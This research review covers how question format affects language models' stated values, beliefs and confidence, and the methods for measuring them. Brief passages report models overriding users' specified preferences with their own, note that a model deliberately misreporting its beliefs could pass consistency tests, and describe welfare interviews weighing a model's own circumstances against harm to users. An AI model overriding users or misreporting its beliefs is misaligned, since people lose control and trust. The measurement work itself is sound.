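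Song and colleagues argue that models recognize what a questionnaire item measures and answer accordingly. When asked whether an item measured a given value, the models had an F1 score of about 0.7 on the questionnaires (1 is perfect) but only 0.09 on the everyday responses, for values and traits together. The researchers also reworded items to hide their purpose, for example changing "is talkative" on a personality questionnaire to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". This made answers to personality items on the same trait much less consistent. The effect on the value questionnaire was weaker and not statistically significant.

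A noisy measure can also produce a low correlation. Responses that expressed the same value were no more alike in probability than responses grouped at random. The models may have no consistent values in ordinary conversation, or the probability of a fixed text may depend too much on its wording to reveal them. In either case, the ranking based on probabilities is too weak to show that the questionnaire ranking is wrong.

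### Different questions

Even with perfect measurement, the rankings might differ because the methods measure different things. An abstract question about truthfulness and care is about which matters more in general, while a dilemma sets a particular amount of one against a particular amount of the other. Someone can put truthfulness first and still tell a small lie to save a life, without contradiction. A model that suggests a relaxing weekend to a tired user may be responding to what the user needs, in which case the suggestion is weak evidence of how the model ranks pleasure. Disagreement between two methods therefore doesn't show that either is wrong.

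In Song and colleagues' human data, people's questionnaire scores predicted which of the everyday responses they would say matched their own thinking, even for people whose data the researchers hadn't used to link responses to values. The two instruments in this comparison therefore measure something in common in people, so it is reasonable to expect some agreement between them in models.

But the people judged how well a response matched their thinking, which is another self-description, while the models' scores came from the probability of producing the response. Researchers could remove this difference by asking the models to make the same judgments. If those judgments agreed with the questionnaires and the response probabilities still didn't, the mismatch would be between how models describe themselves and how they respond, and the choice of queries couldn't explain it.

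## Is there a stable belief behind answers that differ by format?

Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30%. In a new conversation, it turns down a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, although the bet is worth taking at any chance above 20%. The two answers conflict if they reflect the same belief, but it isn't obvious that they reflect the same one.

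The model may have one degree of belief that the two formats convert into answers differently, as in the response functions of Smolin and Wilder. Or it may form a view of the patient only when prompted, based on whatever the prompt brings up, so that a question about risk and a question about a bet lead to different judgments. A sceptic would say that nothing in the model counts as a belief, and that each answer is just text that suits its prompt.

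All three positions have good arguments. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also contradict themselves when a question is reframed and break the rules of probability, yet we still credit them with beliefs. The view that models construct their answers fits the evidence that hearsay, stray remarks and neighbouring questions change those answers. The sceptic can reply that training rewards text that fits its prompt and doesn't require answers in separate conversations to agree.

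The dispute is partly about what the word "belief" requires. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) argues that stricter definitions exclude many beliefs that people hold, and asks instead whether a system responds to new information and shows some logical consistency. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found that models can give coherent answers on particular datasets, but acknowledges that this is evidence of belief only to those who accept question answering as a measure of it. Smolin and Wilder start from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them, so claims about a model's beliefs can be tested.

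| Position | What an observer should find |
|---|---|
| One belief, several response functions | Answers in one format predict answers about the same case in another |
| Judgments built on the spot | Answers agree when they follow from the same considerations, and vary when the considerations do |
| No belief | Answers depend on the wording of each prompt and predict little about one another |

### Non-attitudes and considerations

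Survey researchers have had a similar argument about people. The American National Election Study interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Philip Converse noticed that people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted those in 1958. If opinions had drifted gradually, the link would have been weaker over four years than over two. Converse concluded in 1964 that some people had a fixed opinion and the rest had none and answered more or less at random. He called these answers non-attitudes. If 30% of people have fixed opinions and the others toss a coin each time, the correlation between two interviews is 0.3 however far apart they are.

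Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the same data fit a population in which nearly everyone has a stable opinion but vague questions measure it badly. Measurement error also lowers the correlation between people's answers at two different times by the same amount, however far apart those times are.

In 1992 John Zaller proposed an account between the two. People hold many considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer from those that come to mind. Someone with seven reasons for a policy and three against, who answers from whichever reason comes up first, will support it 70% of the time. Their answers vary even though their underlying reasons stay the same. A biased coin could also give 70%, so repeating the question can't distinguish such a person from the coin. Controlling which reasons come to mind can distinguish them, and researchers can do this directly with a language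 model by fixing the reasoning that precedes its answer.

### Sixteen answers about each case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains. The models judged whether American health-survey participants had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether the average outcome of a social science experiment would be higher in one condition than in the other. Each domain had 500 cases, and each case came with 16 prompts. These are the prompts about kidney disease:

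| Type of prompt | Prompts | What the model has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | The probability of disease, from 0 to 1 |
| Ordered categories | 2 | One of five verbal categories; one of five probability ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Whether to recommend screening |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Whether to screen, if the rule is to screen at a probability of at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
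| Bet | 4 | Whether to accept a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not |
| Decision with error costs | 4 | Whether to screen, if missing a case costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as screening a healthy person |

The last three rows describe the same four decisions in different words. Let p be the probability of disease and r the number of points a bet can win. On average, the bet earns

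r·p − (1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). For the error costs, let screening a healthy person cost 1 and missing a case cost r. Screening then costs 1 − p on average and not screening costs r·p, so screening is cheaper when r·p − (1 − p) is positive, which is the same condition. With r = 4 the threshold is 20%. For a patient with a probability of 30%, the bet earns 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = 0.5 points, and screening costs 0.7 compared with 1.2 for not screening, again a difference of 0.5. The equivalence assumes that the model is neutral about risk. A cautious bettor could decline a bet just above the threshold without contradicting any stated belief.

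Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number per case, the latent variable z, is enough to predict a model's answers. Suppose a model screens a patient under the 5% and 10% rules but not under the 20% rule. Then z probably lies between 0.10 and 0.20, so the model should state a probability of about 0.15, accept the 9-point bet and decline the 4-point one. Smolin and Wilder estimated the response functions on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports.

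For the most capable models, the concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, so 0.5 is again chance. The predictions also explained 60–90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two numbers for z, or more flexible response functions, did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the method also worked on a framing and a domain that the researchers had left out when estimating the response functions.

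A single stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers combined. Smolin and Wilder compared how far each raised concordance above 0.5. For example, if the other 15 answers give a concordance of 0.90 and the stated number alone gives 0.86, the number captures 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the predictive power. In the best models the share was above 90%. Verbalized probabilities therefore look much more informative than the many answers of 95 in the confidence studies might suggest, though in those studies models were rating their own answers, and here they were judging patients, players and experiments.

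### What one number leaves open

These results are strong evidence that capable models' answers are related to one another. But some of the agreement comes from the prompts themselves. Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, and 12 of the 13 decisions are hard to make without estimating a probability. If a model writes "about 15%" in its reasoning and compares that with the threshold, its decision will be consistent with its stated probability as long as it makes a similar estimate each time. The plain decision is a better test of whether a belief guides action when nobody mentions probability, but it is only one of the 13 prompts.

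The models also can't have had a view of these patients before the prompts described them, so they formed every judgment in the kidney test after reading the prompt. A high concordance shows that a model forms these judgments in much the same way whichever question follows. A short program that calculated a patient's risk from age and blood pressure and then applied each threshold would score almost perfectly. An interpretationist can accept that the program has a belief in a thin sense, but someone who thinks belief requires more will conclude that the test is too easy.

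Concordance, like AUROC, depends only on order, which is its main limit for studying format effects. Suppose a betting prompt makes a model behave as if the threshold were 35% when it should be 20%. The model will decline the bet for every patient whose risk is between 20% and 35%, but it will still accept more readily for patients at higher risk, so its predictions can rank the cases as well as before. Something like this happened in the weaker models, which often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent threshold. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder plot, the fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones.

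The method also can't show whether the stated numbers are at the right level, because it defines the scale of z by assuming that the model's stated probability equals z on average. If a different response scale raised every stated number, the estimates of z and the fitted thresholds would rise together, and the predictions would be almost the same. When Smolin and Wilder asked for a number, they used only a scale from 0 to 1, so their results don't conflict with evidence that end points and granularity change stated confidence. Their list of probability ranges might also produce a format effect. For kidney disease, four of the five ranges were below 30%, much like the low television scale that led people to report less viewing.

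Questions in all three domains also have factually correct answers. Kamal and colleagues found that models' opinions were less consistent across prompts than their factual answers, so the results may not carry over to values.

### One model and many conversations

A belief could belong to a model's fixed weights or to a single conversation. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) illustrates the difference with a small model trained on an invented encyclopedia whose authors disagreed. Articles sampled from the model contradicted each other, but within an article the model could keep to one author's beliefs. If a model states 0.9 confidence in half its conversations and 0.3 in the other half, the average of 0.6 is misleading because it doesn't describe any of them.

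Smolin and Wilder looked for a stable belief in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases per domain. They had each model reason about a case five times without committing to a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variance within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This share doesn't show how much the answers varied overall. If the stated probabilities for one case had a standard deviation of 4 points, for example, the reasoning would account for a standard deviation of about 2.8.

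They then took 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 answers after each one. Answers generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same reasoning, but those that followed different reasoning usually still predicted each other well above chance. This resembles Zaller's account, with the model's weights supplying a fairly stable stock of considerations and each conversation drawing a sample that shapes the answers after it. The evidence comes from two models, neither the strongest in the study, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in models such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

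### When actions don't follow stated confidence

Other studies have found larger gaps between what models state and what they do. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of future events, then had them bet on the same events at prediction market odds. A model that gives an event 40% when the market gives it 70% should bet against it. No model's bets matched its stated probabilities more than 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models' bets contradicted theirs more often than not. Yet each model's bets under two payoff rules agreed about 85–90% of the time, so the bets weren't random.

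Unlike the earlier question, the betting prompt gave the models the market's probability. A model that moved its estimate from 40% part of the way towards a market probability of 70% should still bet against the event, because its estimate would still be below the market's. But the prompt also stressed that the market was fair. A model that took this to mean that the market's probability was correct would have no reason to prefer either side. Choosing at random could then explain being wrong half the time, but not more than half. The remaining errors may occur because models bet on whatever they expect to happen. If a model gives an event 80% and the market gives it 90%, the right bet is against the event, even though it will probably happen.

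The same GPT-4o models acted consistently with their confidence on another task, so confidence seems to guide some of a model's actions but not others. Pal and colleagues told the models that an answer was incorrect and recorded whether they changed it. On a scale where 1 means that a model always defends an answer more often when it is more confident, and −1 means the reverse, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88 when confidence was measured at the token level.

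A model can also keep answering when its stated confidence is too low to justify the risk. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering maximizes the expected score only if confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is the earlier threshold with r = 1/λ. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. The models still answered almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%.

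Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, and it shouldn't have, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues count the lack of change as a failure, but the actual failure was in how the models decided when to answer. When the researchers applied the threshold rule to the models' stated confidence, all ten lost fewer points on the hard test at penalties of 10 or more. Always abstaining would have done even better, with a score of 0, so the gain mainly shows that the models answered too often and is weaker evidence of how informative their confidence was.

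Actions can also change while stated probabilities stay nearly the same. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models about market movements that nobody could predict. As the prompt displayed more professional-looking data, the share of replies that committed to a direction rose from 6.5% to 54.0%, but stated probabilities barely changed. A panel of invented figures had almost the same effect as a panel of real ones. In the latent-variable model, this means the display changed the response function for the decision but not z.

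### Information missing from the number

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models' stated probabilities without assuming what the models' preferences were. They gave four kinds of medical case to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation the model stated a probability of disease, and in another it diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred.

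If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about a patient, also knowing its decision shouldn't improve predictions of the disease. Among patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of disease, for example, 40% of those it diagnoses might turn out to be ill, compared with 25% of the others. Its decisions would then contain information missing from the stated probability. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, mostly by small margins. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 15% for Llama and 5–6% for the others.

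Rounding could explain part of this. If a model writes 30% for patients it judges to be at 28% and 32%, it can still make different decisions for them. Recalibrating the numbers didn't remove the failure, but that doesn't rule out rounding, because recalibration can't separate patients who received the same number. Random variation in the stated number would have a similar effect, because the decision would then give more information about the same judgment. So a model with a single underlying belief can fail the test. Smolin and Wilder repeated the test with z inferred from all 16 answers, and for capable models the decisions added little information. That version is easier to pass, because the estimate of z already uses the decision being tested.

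Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one (Llama on children with fever). Passing both tests would show only that the model behaves like some agent that holds the stated belief, and a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

Preferences may explain other gaps. A model that declines a bet at favourable odds may believe the odds but dislike betting. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second study by Yamin and colleagues, who inferred the preferences that best explain a model's beliefs and decisions together. Models tended to revert to their own preferences when the user had specified different ones.

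For questions of fact, these studies suggest that capable models form judgments that carry over from one format to another, but the way they turn those judgments into answers can ignore the stakes or depend on irrelevant details. The clearest failures come mostly from older or smaller models, and they involve decisions, such as whether to abstain, where a habit of always answering could override the judgment.

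### Could the method work for values?

A researcher could try the same approach on values, perhaps with 500 policies instead of 500 patients. The model could rate each policy, say how much it agrees with a statement about the policy and with the opposite statement, choose between pairs of policies, and draft advice. The researcher would use some of these formats to estimate a single degree of support for each policy. If those estimates predicted the answers in the other formats, that would be evidence of an attitude behind the answers. The test would need many policies, because with only one the researcher could not check whether different formats rank policies in the same order.

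Several parts of the method would be harder to apply to values. Probability gives factual judgments a common scale, and decision theory shows which bets and thresholds are equivalent. No similar rule links a given rating of honesty to the loss of kindness a model should accept for it. The researcher could recover the order of the policies but would have to choose the scale.

A good prediction would also be harder to interpret for policies than for kidney disease, because a model that tracked how acceptable each policy sounds to most people would give consistent answers in every format without supporting any of the policies. This problem hardly arises for kidney disease, since the task is to judge how likely the disease looks. One number per policy may also not be enough if a model mixes several value orderings.

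The limited evidence suggests that models would do worse on such a test for values than for facts. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found that models contradict their earlier moral judgments when a scenario changes slightly but the ethical stance they are told to take stays the same. *Incoherent Values?* tests for one kind of circular preference, in which a model prefers an improved option A+ to A, and A to B, but B to A+. It concludes that models still fall short of coherent values.

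### Self-ratings in two system cards

Anthropic asks its models about their own situation, where neither the researcher nor the model can look up the answer. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports automated interviews on 41 questions, such as whether the model minds being retired. Anthropic ran about 25 interviews per question, varying the interviewer's style, persona and follow-up questions. On questions about potentially negative aspects of its situation, the model rated its feelings from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), with 4 as neutral. Anthropic repeated the interviews with Claude Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026).

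| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-rating, 1 to 7 | 4.66 | 4.41 |
| Difference between positively and negatively leading interviewers | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Consistency of positions, scored by a model out of 10 | 7.56 | 7.53 |

The ratings are fairly stable. Switching between interviewers who push in opposite directions moves them by about a tenth of the scale. But that is more than twice the difference between the two models, so comparing them requires using the same mix of interviewers for both. Every rating used the same seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint, so the interviews show how the conversation affects the ratings but not how the scale does. A scale from −3 to +3 might give a different average.

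Probability estimates varied more. In the automated interviews, Opus 5 put the chance that it is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) at 41% on average. In three interviews where it could read internal documents and question a researcher, it said 15–35%. Anthropic suggests the model may have anchored on the documents, which included answers from the earlier model Mythos 5, whose average was 24%. The blogger thezvi suspects the same in *Claude Opus 5*, and had warned in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that the circumstances of a conversation strongly affect what models say about their own welfare.

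The lower figures could be a response to new evidence, as we would expect from a belief, or copied from a number in the documents. Changing the documents' 24% to 60% without changing the arguments would help distinguish these explanations. With only three interviews, chance may also have played a part.

The consistency of a model's ratings doesn't show why it gives them. In 74% of its responses, Opus 5 raised the possibility that it answers positively only because of its training, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 94%. Anthropic considers the concern valid but doesn't take the models' raising it as evidence that training distorted the ratings, because their training data may contain discussions of the problem.

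In the Opus 5 tests, one change of wording showed that the model had misunderstood a question. Anthropic had models choose between improving their own circumstances and avoiding some harm to users. Under the old prompt, Opus 5 reasoned that it would refuse to cause harm anyway, so it could choose the improvement without harming users. After Anthropic made clear that the harm would happen unless the model chose to avoid it, every model became more averse to harm. The earlier choices partly reflected how Opus 5 had interpreted the question, so they were weaker evidence of how much it valued its own welfare than they had seemed.

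## How can a question be asked so that its format does not decide the answer?

No question format is neutral, but researchers can try to reduce format effects. They can vary the format and average the answers, correct the answers afterwards, or let the model write freely and then place the text on a scale. Asking in both orders is the most familiar remedy, but it can hide bias without removing it.

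### Balancing the order

Suppose a model chooses between honesty and kindness 40 times, and the researcher lists honesty first in half the prompts.

| Model | Chooses honesty when listed first | Chooses honesty when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% |
| Indifferent | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Prefers honesty | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% |

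If each pair of values is shown in both orders, a model that always picks the first option will pick each value 50% of the time, so it looks indifferent although it ignores both values. Swapping the order changes how often this model picks a given value by 100 percentage points, compared with zero for a model that really is indifferent.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found the same problem in real models. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas between two values, 40 times each, and measured how decided each model was with

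extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 · |P − 0.5|,

where P is the share of replies that choose a particular value. GPT-5.5 scored 0.95, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.06. DeepSeek looked undecided, but it had answered "B" 95% of the time, whichever value B stood for. Its score is too low even for a model that chooses at random, because 40 coin tosses rarely split exactly 20–20 and would give an extremity of about 0.13.

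Won and colleagues recommend reporting position lock, the share of dilemmas on which a model chooses the same letter most often in both orders of the options. DeepSeek did so on all 18 dilemmas, Opus on 11 and GPT-5.5 on none. A model that picked between the two letters at random would do so on about 6. With 20 replies per order, each letter has a 0.41 chance of getting a majority, so the chance that the same letter gets a majority in both orders is 2 × 0.41² = 0.34. Opus is above that level, but Claude Sonnet 5, with 9, isn't clearly above it.

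When the researchers used different software to reach the models and allowed reasoning, position lock fell to 4 of 18 for both DeepSeek and Opus, and extremity rose to 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.64 for Opus. Reasoning can't fully explain the rise in extremity, because Opus had already reached 0.66 when only the software changed.

A partial position bias also distorts the average across the two orders. Suppose a model prefers honesty by 0.5 in log-odds, which should lead it to choose honesty 62% of the time, but listing an option first adds 4 to its log-odds and listing it second subtracts 4. The model then chooses honesty 99% of the time when it is listed first and 3% when it is listed second, for an average of 51%. Averaging the log-odds instead, (4.5 − 3.5) / 2, recovers the 0.5. This method assumes that the effects of preference and position add together, and it fails for a model that always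 picks the first option, because its log-odds are infinite.

### Pairing opposite statements

Swapping the order of the options doesn't remove a model's habit of agreeing, because the model can choose "agree" wherever it appears in the list. Pairing statements with their opposites can separate this habit from the model's opinion. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this approach on 56 models and 29 measures of personality and risk-taking.

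A person who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". Across people, average answers to the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 on the five main personality traits. Across models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. If ρ is the correlation, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from response habits is

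(1 + ρ) / 2,

which gives 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. The share would also be high if training had given all the models the same personality. But the models' trait scores clustered near the middle of the scale, so many of them were probably responding only weakly to the content. Some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end, so acquiescence alone can't explain the habits. The ten proprietary models had about half the bias of the open ones.

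Meyer and colleagues also show why consistent answers can mislead. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well the items agree, was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced questionnaires, agreement fell to about zero. Reversing the response scale for the whole questionnaire didn't change this pattern.

### Several wordings

Averaging over different wordings of a question makes the result depend less on any one prompt, and some evidence supports it for factual questions. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling answers across paraphrases improved calibration. But *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that no prompt style was consistently best calibrated and that some prompts lowered calibration error without improving discrimination.

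*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measures how stable confidence is across equivalent prompts. Its robustness score, which needs no answer key, is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence scores for the same answer, averaged over questions. The score always looks high because the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and even a robustness of 0.90 means a typical spread of 10 percentage points. A method that always reports 0.8 confidence gets a perfect score, so the paper also tests whether confidence changes when the answer's meaning does. Most methods did poorly on that test.

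To tell whether the format matters more than the thing being measured, the spread in answers across formats has to be compared with the effect of that thing. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison directly. Thirteen small open models answered personality questions as five different personas. For each persona, the researchers combined five versions each of the persona's description, the instruction, the question and the answer symbols, for 625 prompts per question. Switching between two equivalent prompts typically moved the answer by half a point to a full point on a five-point scale. The instruction and the symbols usually mattered more than the wording of the question.

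They then calculated how much of the explained variation came from the prompt versions and how much from the personas. If the personas explain 20% of the variation and the prompt versions explain 30%, the share due to format is 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%. This share exceeded 50% for many questions, even in the largest models, which had 14 billion parameters. It depends on the choice of personas, since five personas with similar personalities would make any format effect look large.

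*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* lists five sources of variation in models' labels: the definition of what is being measured, the prompt and its context, the model, how the label is extracted from the output, and how the researcher combines the results. For a single label, its protocol recommends three to five wordings, each repeated 20 times on two models, for a total of 120 to 200 replies per text. The researcher combines the repeats first, then the wordings, then the models. The supporting experiments mostly change one thing at a time on the same pair of business descriptions, so they show that each source can matter but not how much it contributes in general.

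Averaging answers across very different formats can be misleading because it can hide disagreement between them. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini was asked whether one business model was better than another. It almost always answered "no" to a yes/no question but leaned towards yes on a five-point scale and when giving a probability.

### Repeats and analysis

Choices made after writing the question can matter as much as its format. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey and compared their answers with people's. When Mistral reasoned before answering, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.022 with sampled answers and 0.188 when it always used the most likely next token. The difference between Americans and Britons was 0.009, and between Germans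 and Iranians it was 0.069. Depending on the sampling method, the same model therefore looks almost as close to Americans as people in another Western country are, or further from them than any two countries in the study are from each other.

A model's most likely answer can be far from its average answer. If a model answers with a 1 in 60% of conversations and a 10 in the rest, its most likely answer is 1, but its average is 4.6. Libovický found that the mean squared difference took about 100 samples to stabilize.

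Comparing only average answers can also overstate how closely a model resembles a population. Mistral's sampled answers were close to Americans' on average, but the correlations between its answers to different questions were much further from Americans' than those of any other country in the study.

### Recalibrating each format

When questions have known answers, a researcher can learn what a model's confidence scores are worth in a given format. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, so that

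corrected log-odds = a · logit(c) + b,

where c is the stated confidence. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.26, a stated 0.95 becomes 0.85, and 0.70 becomes 0.66. A reply of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the researcher must first lower it slightly, which matters for models that write 100 most of the time. Isotonic regression avoids this by fitting a series of steps that never go down.

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression reduced a form of calibration error in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, in one case from 0.55 to 0.02. The two combinations that got worse started with errors below 0.015. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the slope fitted by Platt scaling was positive in all 22 pairs of model and task, so the scaling never changed the order of the scores and couldn't improve discrimination.

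A correction fitted on one format may not carry over to another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets a threshold on token confidence to decide which questions a model should answer, with a target of at most 10% errors. Its guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. A new prompt template can change the distribution of the scores and break this assumption. Changes to the text alone can also weaken a correction. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a correction fitted on ordinary text achieved only 63% of the possible improvement on text in capitals.

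Nor can a correction learned from trivia questions show what a 4 out of 5 means on a question about railways.

### Scoring free text afterwards

A model that answers in its own words doesn't have to choose a number. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) tests a way to assign the number afterward. The researcher writes an example statement, or anchor, for each point on the scale, then uses an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, to measure how similar the reply is to each anchor.

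| Scale point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reply (invented) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Weight | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The weights come from a softmax with a temperature of 0.2. The weighted average is 3.06, so the reply scores 3. The method always stretches the similarities to the full range, so even a refusal gets a score. The researcher therefore has to remove refusals before scoring.

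On 69 short texts written by people, the embedding method's score matched the intended rating in 65–67% of cases and was within one point in 91%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better when it rated the texts directly, with 87% exact matches and no error larger than one point. Vera Pichardo argues that the embedding method's advantage is independence, because a model that rates its own text may share the text's biases. On 345 texts written by Claude, however, GPT-4o's ratings had almost the same pattern of errors as Claude's own, so self-rating added little bias. The language models' ratings were on average 0.15 to 0.23 points too low, while the embedding method's were 0.08 too high. The embedding method may therefore be better for averages over many texts, and direct rating better for individual texts.

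Neither approach removes the influence of the scale. In an early test with 17 texts, replacing formal anchors such as "I am very dissatisfied" with everyday descriptions raised exact matches from 53% to 82%, so the format effect now comes from the wording of the anchors instead of the question. The method also did worst on how important something is, with 33% exact matches, and many value questionnaires measure importance.

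### A small design

Suppose a researcher asks three models how much they agree that the state should own the railways, using two wordings, two scales (5 or 11 points) and two orders for the answer options (agreement or disagreement first). Each invented score below is the average of 50 replies, normalized so that 1 is full agreement.

| Order, points, wording | Model A | Model B | Model C | A − B | A − C |
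|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree first, 5, first wording | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Agree first, 5, second wording | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Agree first, 11, first wording | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Agree first, 11, second wording | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Disagree first, 5, first wording | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Disagree first, 5, second wording | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
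| Disagree first, 11, first wording | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Disagree first, 11, second wording | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Model A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.07 across the formats. Changing the order moves its score by 0.12, changing the scale moves it by 0.06, and changing the wording moves it by 0.04. The variance each feature contributes is the square of half its effect, so order accounts for 0.0036 of the total variance of 0.0049, or 73%.

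Scores vary across formats by more than the 0.06 difference between models A and B, but A scores higher in every format, so the choice of format does not change which model ranks higher. If single replies have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the mean difference is only 0.007. Both models should be tested in the same formats, because comparing A's score in its lowest-scoring format with B's in its highest would wrongly put B ahead.

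The mean difference between A and C is also 0.06, but here which model looks more supportive depends on the format. On the 11-point scale with disagreement first, C scores higher by three to four standard errors. The researcher should report this interaction instead of ranking the two models.

### Measurement invariance

Even the consistent difference between A and B may not be a difference in attitude. A comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same attitude give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems human tests, states the condition as

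F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where X is the answers, ξ the latent variable and g the group. In a simple version, the average answer is τ + λ·ξ. If A and B have the same attitude and the same λ, but A's τ is 0.06 higher because it agrees more readily, the table would look much the same. Adding the opposite statement would expose this, since A would agree more with that too.

If only λ were equal across models, which is called metric invariance, a researcher could compare how far an argument moves each model but not which model starts out more supportive. Comparing their starting levels also requires equal τ.

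Comparisons between models and people often fail these conditions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which three models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, with a bias of up to 1.5 scale points. Their answers also lacked the five-factor structure of human answers, even where Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable.

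Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, notes that Christian Welzel, who created the human index it uses, rejects strict invariance. It also cites an analysis showing that the index, except for its pro-choice component, fails the test across countries. Holding only models to the strict standard would therefore be unfair, but the index's failure also makes a model's position on a map of national values less certain.

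### What to report

Readers need the full prompt, the scale with its labels and order, the number of repeats, the temperature and the exact model version. They also need to know which software the researchers used and whether the model could reason. When Won and colleagues added a typical agent's system prompt, Opus's choices shifted by an average of 17 percentage points, and its refusals fell from 85 of 720 replies to none. Researchers should count refusals separately and keep the raw replies. An early version of the same study's scoring program extracted an A or B from Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals and hedges, which made the model falsely appear to be locked to one answer position. Researchers should also report the scores for each format alongside the average.

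Good evidence supports comparing the two orders separately, pairing opposite statements, sampling many answers and recalibrating factual confidence within each format. Averaging attitudes over many wordings is plausible, but Schwager and colleagues haven't tested whether it brings simulated answers closer to real people's. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half the items, which would take less work than writing opposite statements, but they haven't tested it either. Scoring free text by similarity has worked fairly well for satisfaction and purchase plans, but it hasn't been tested directly for moral and political values.
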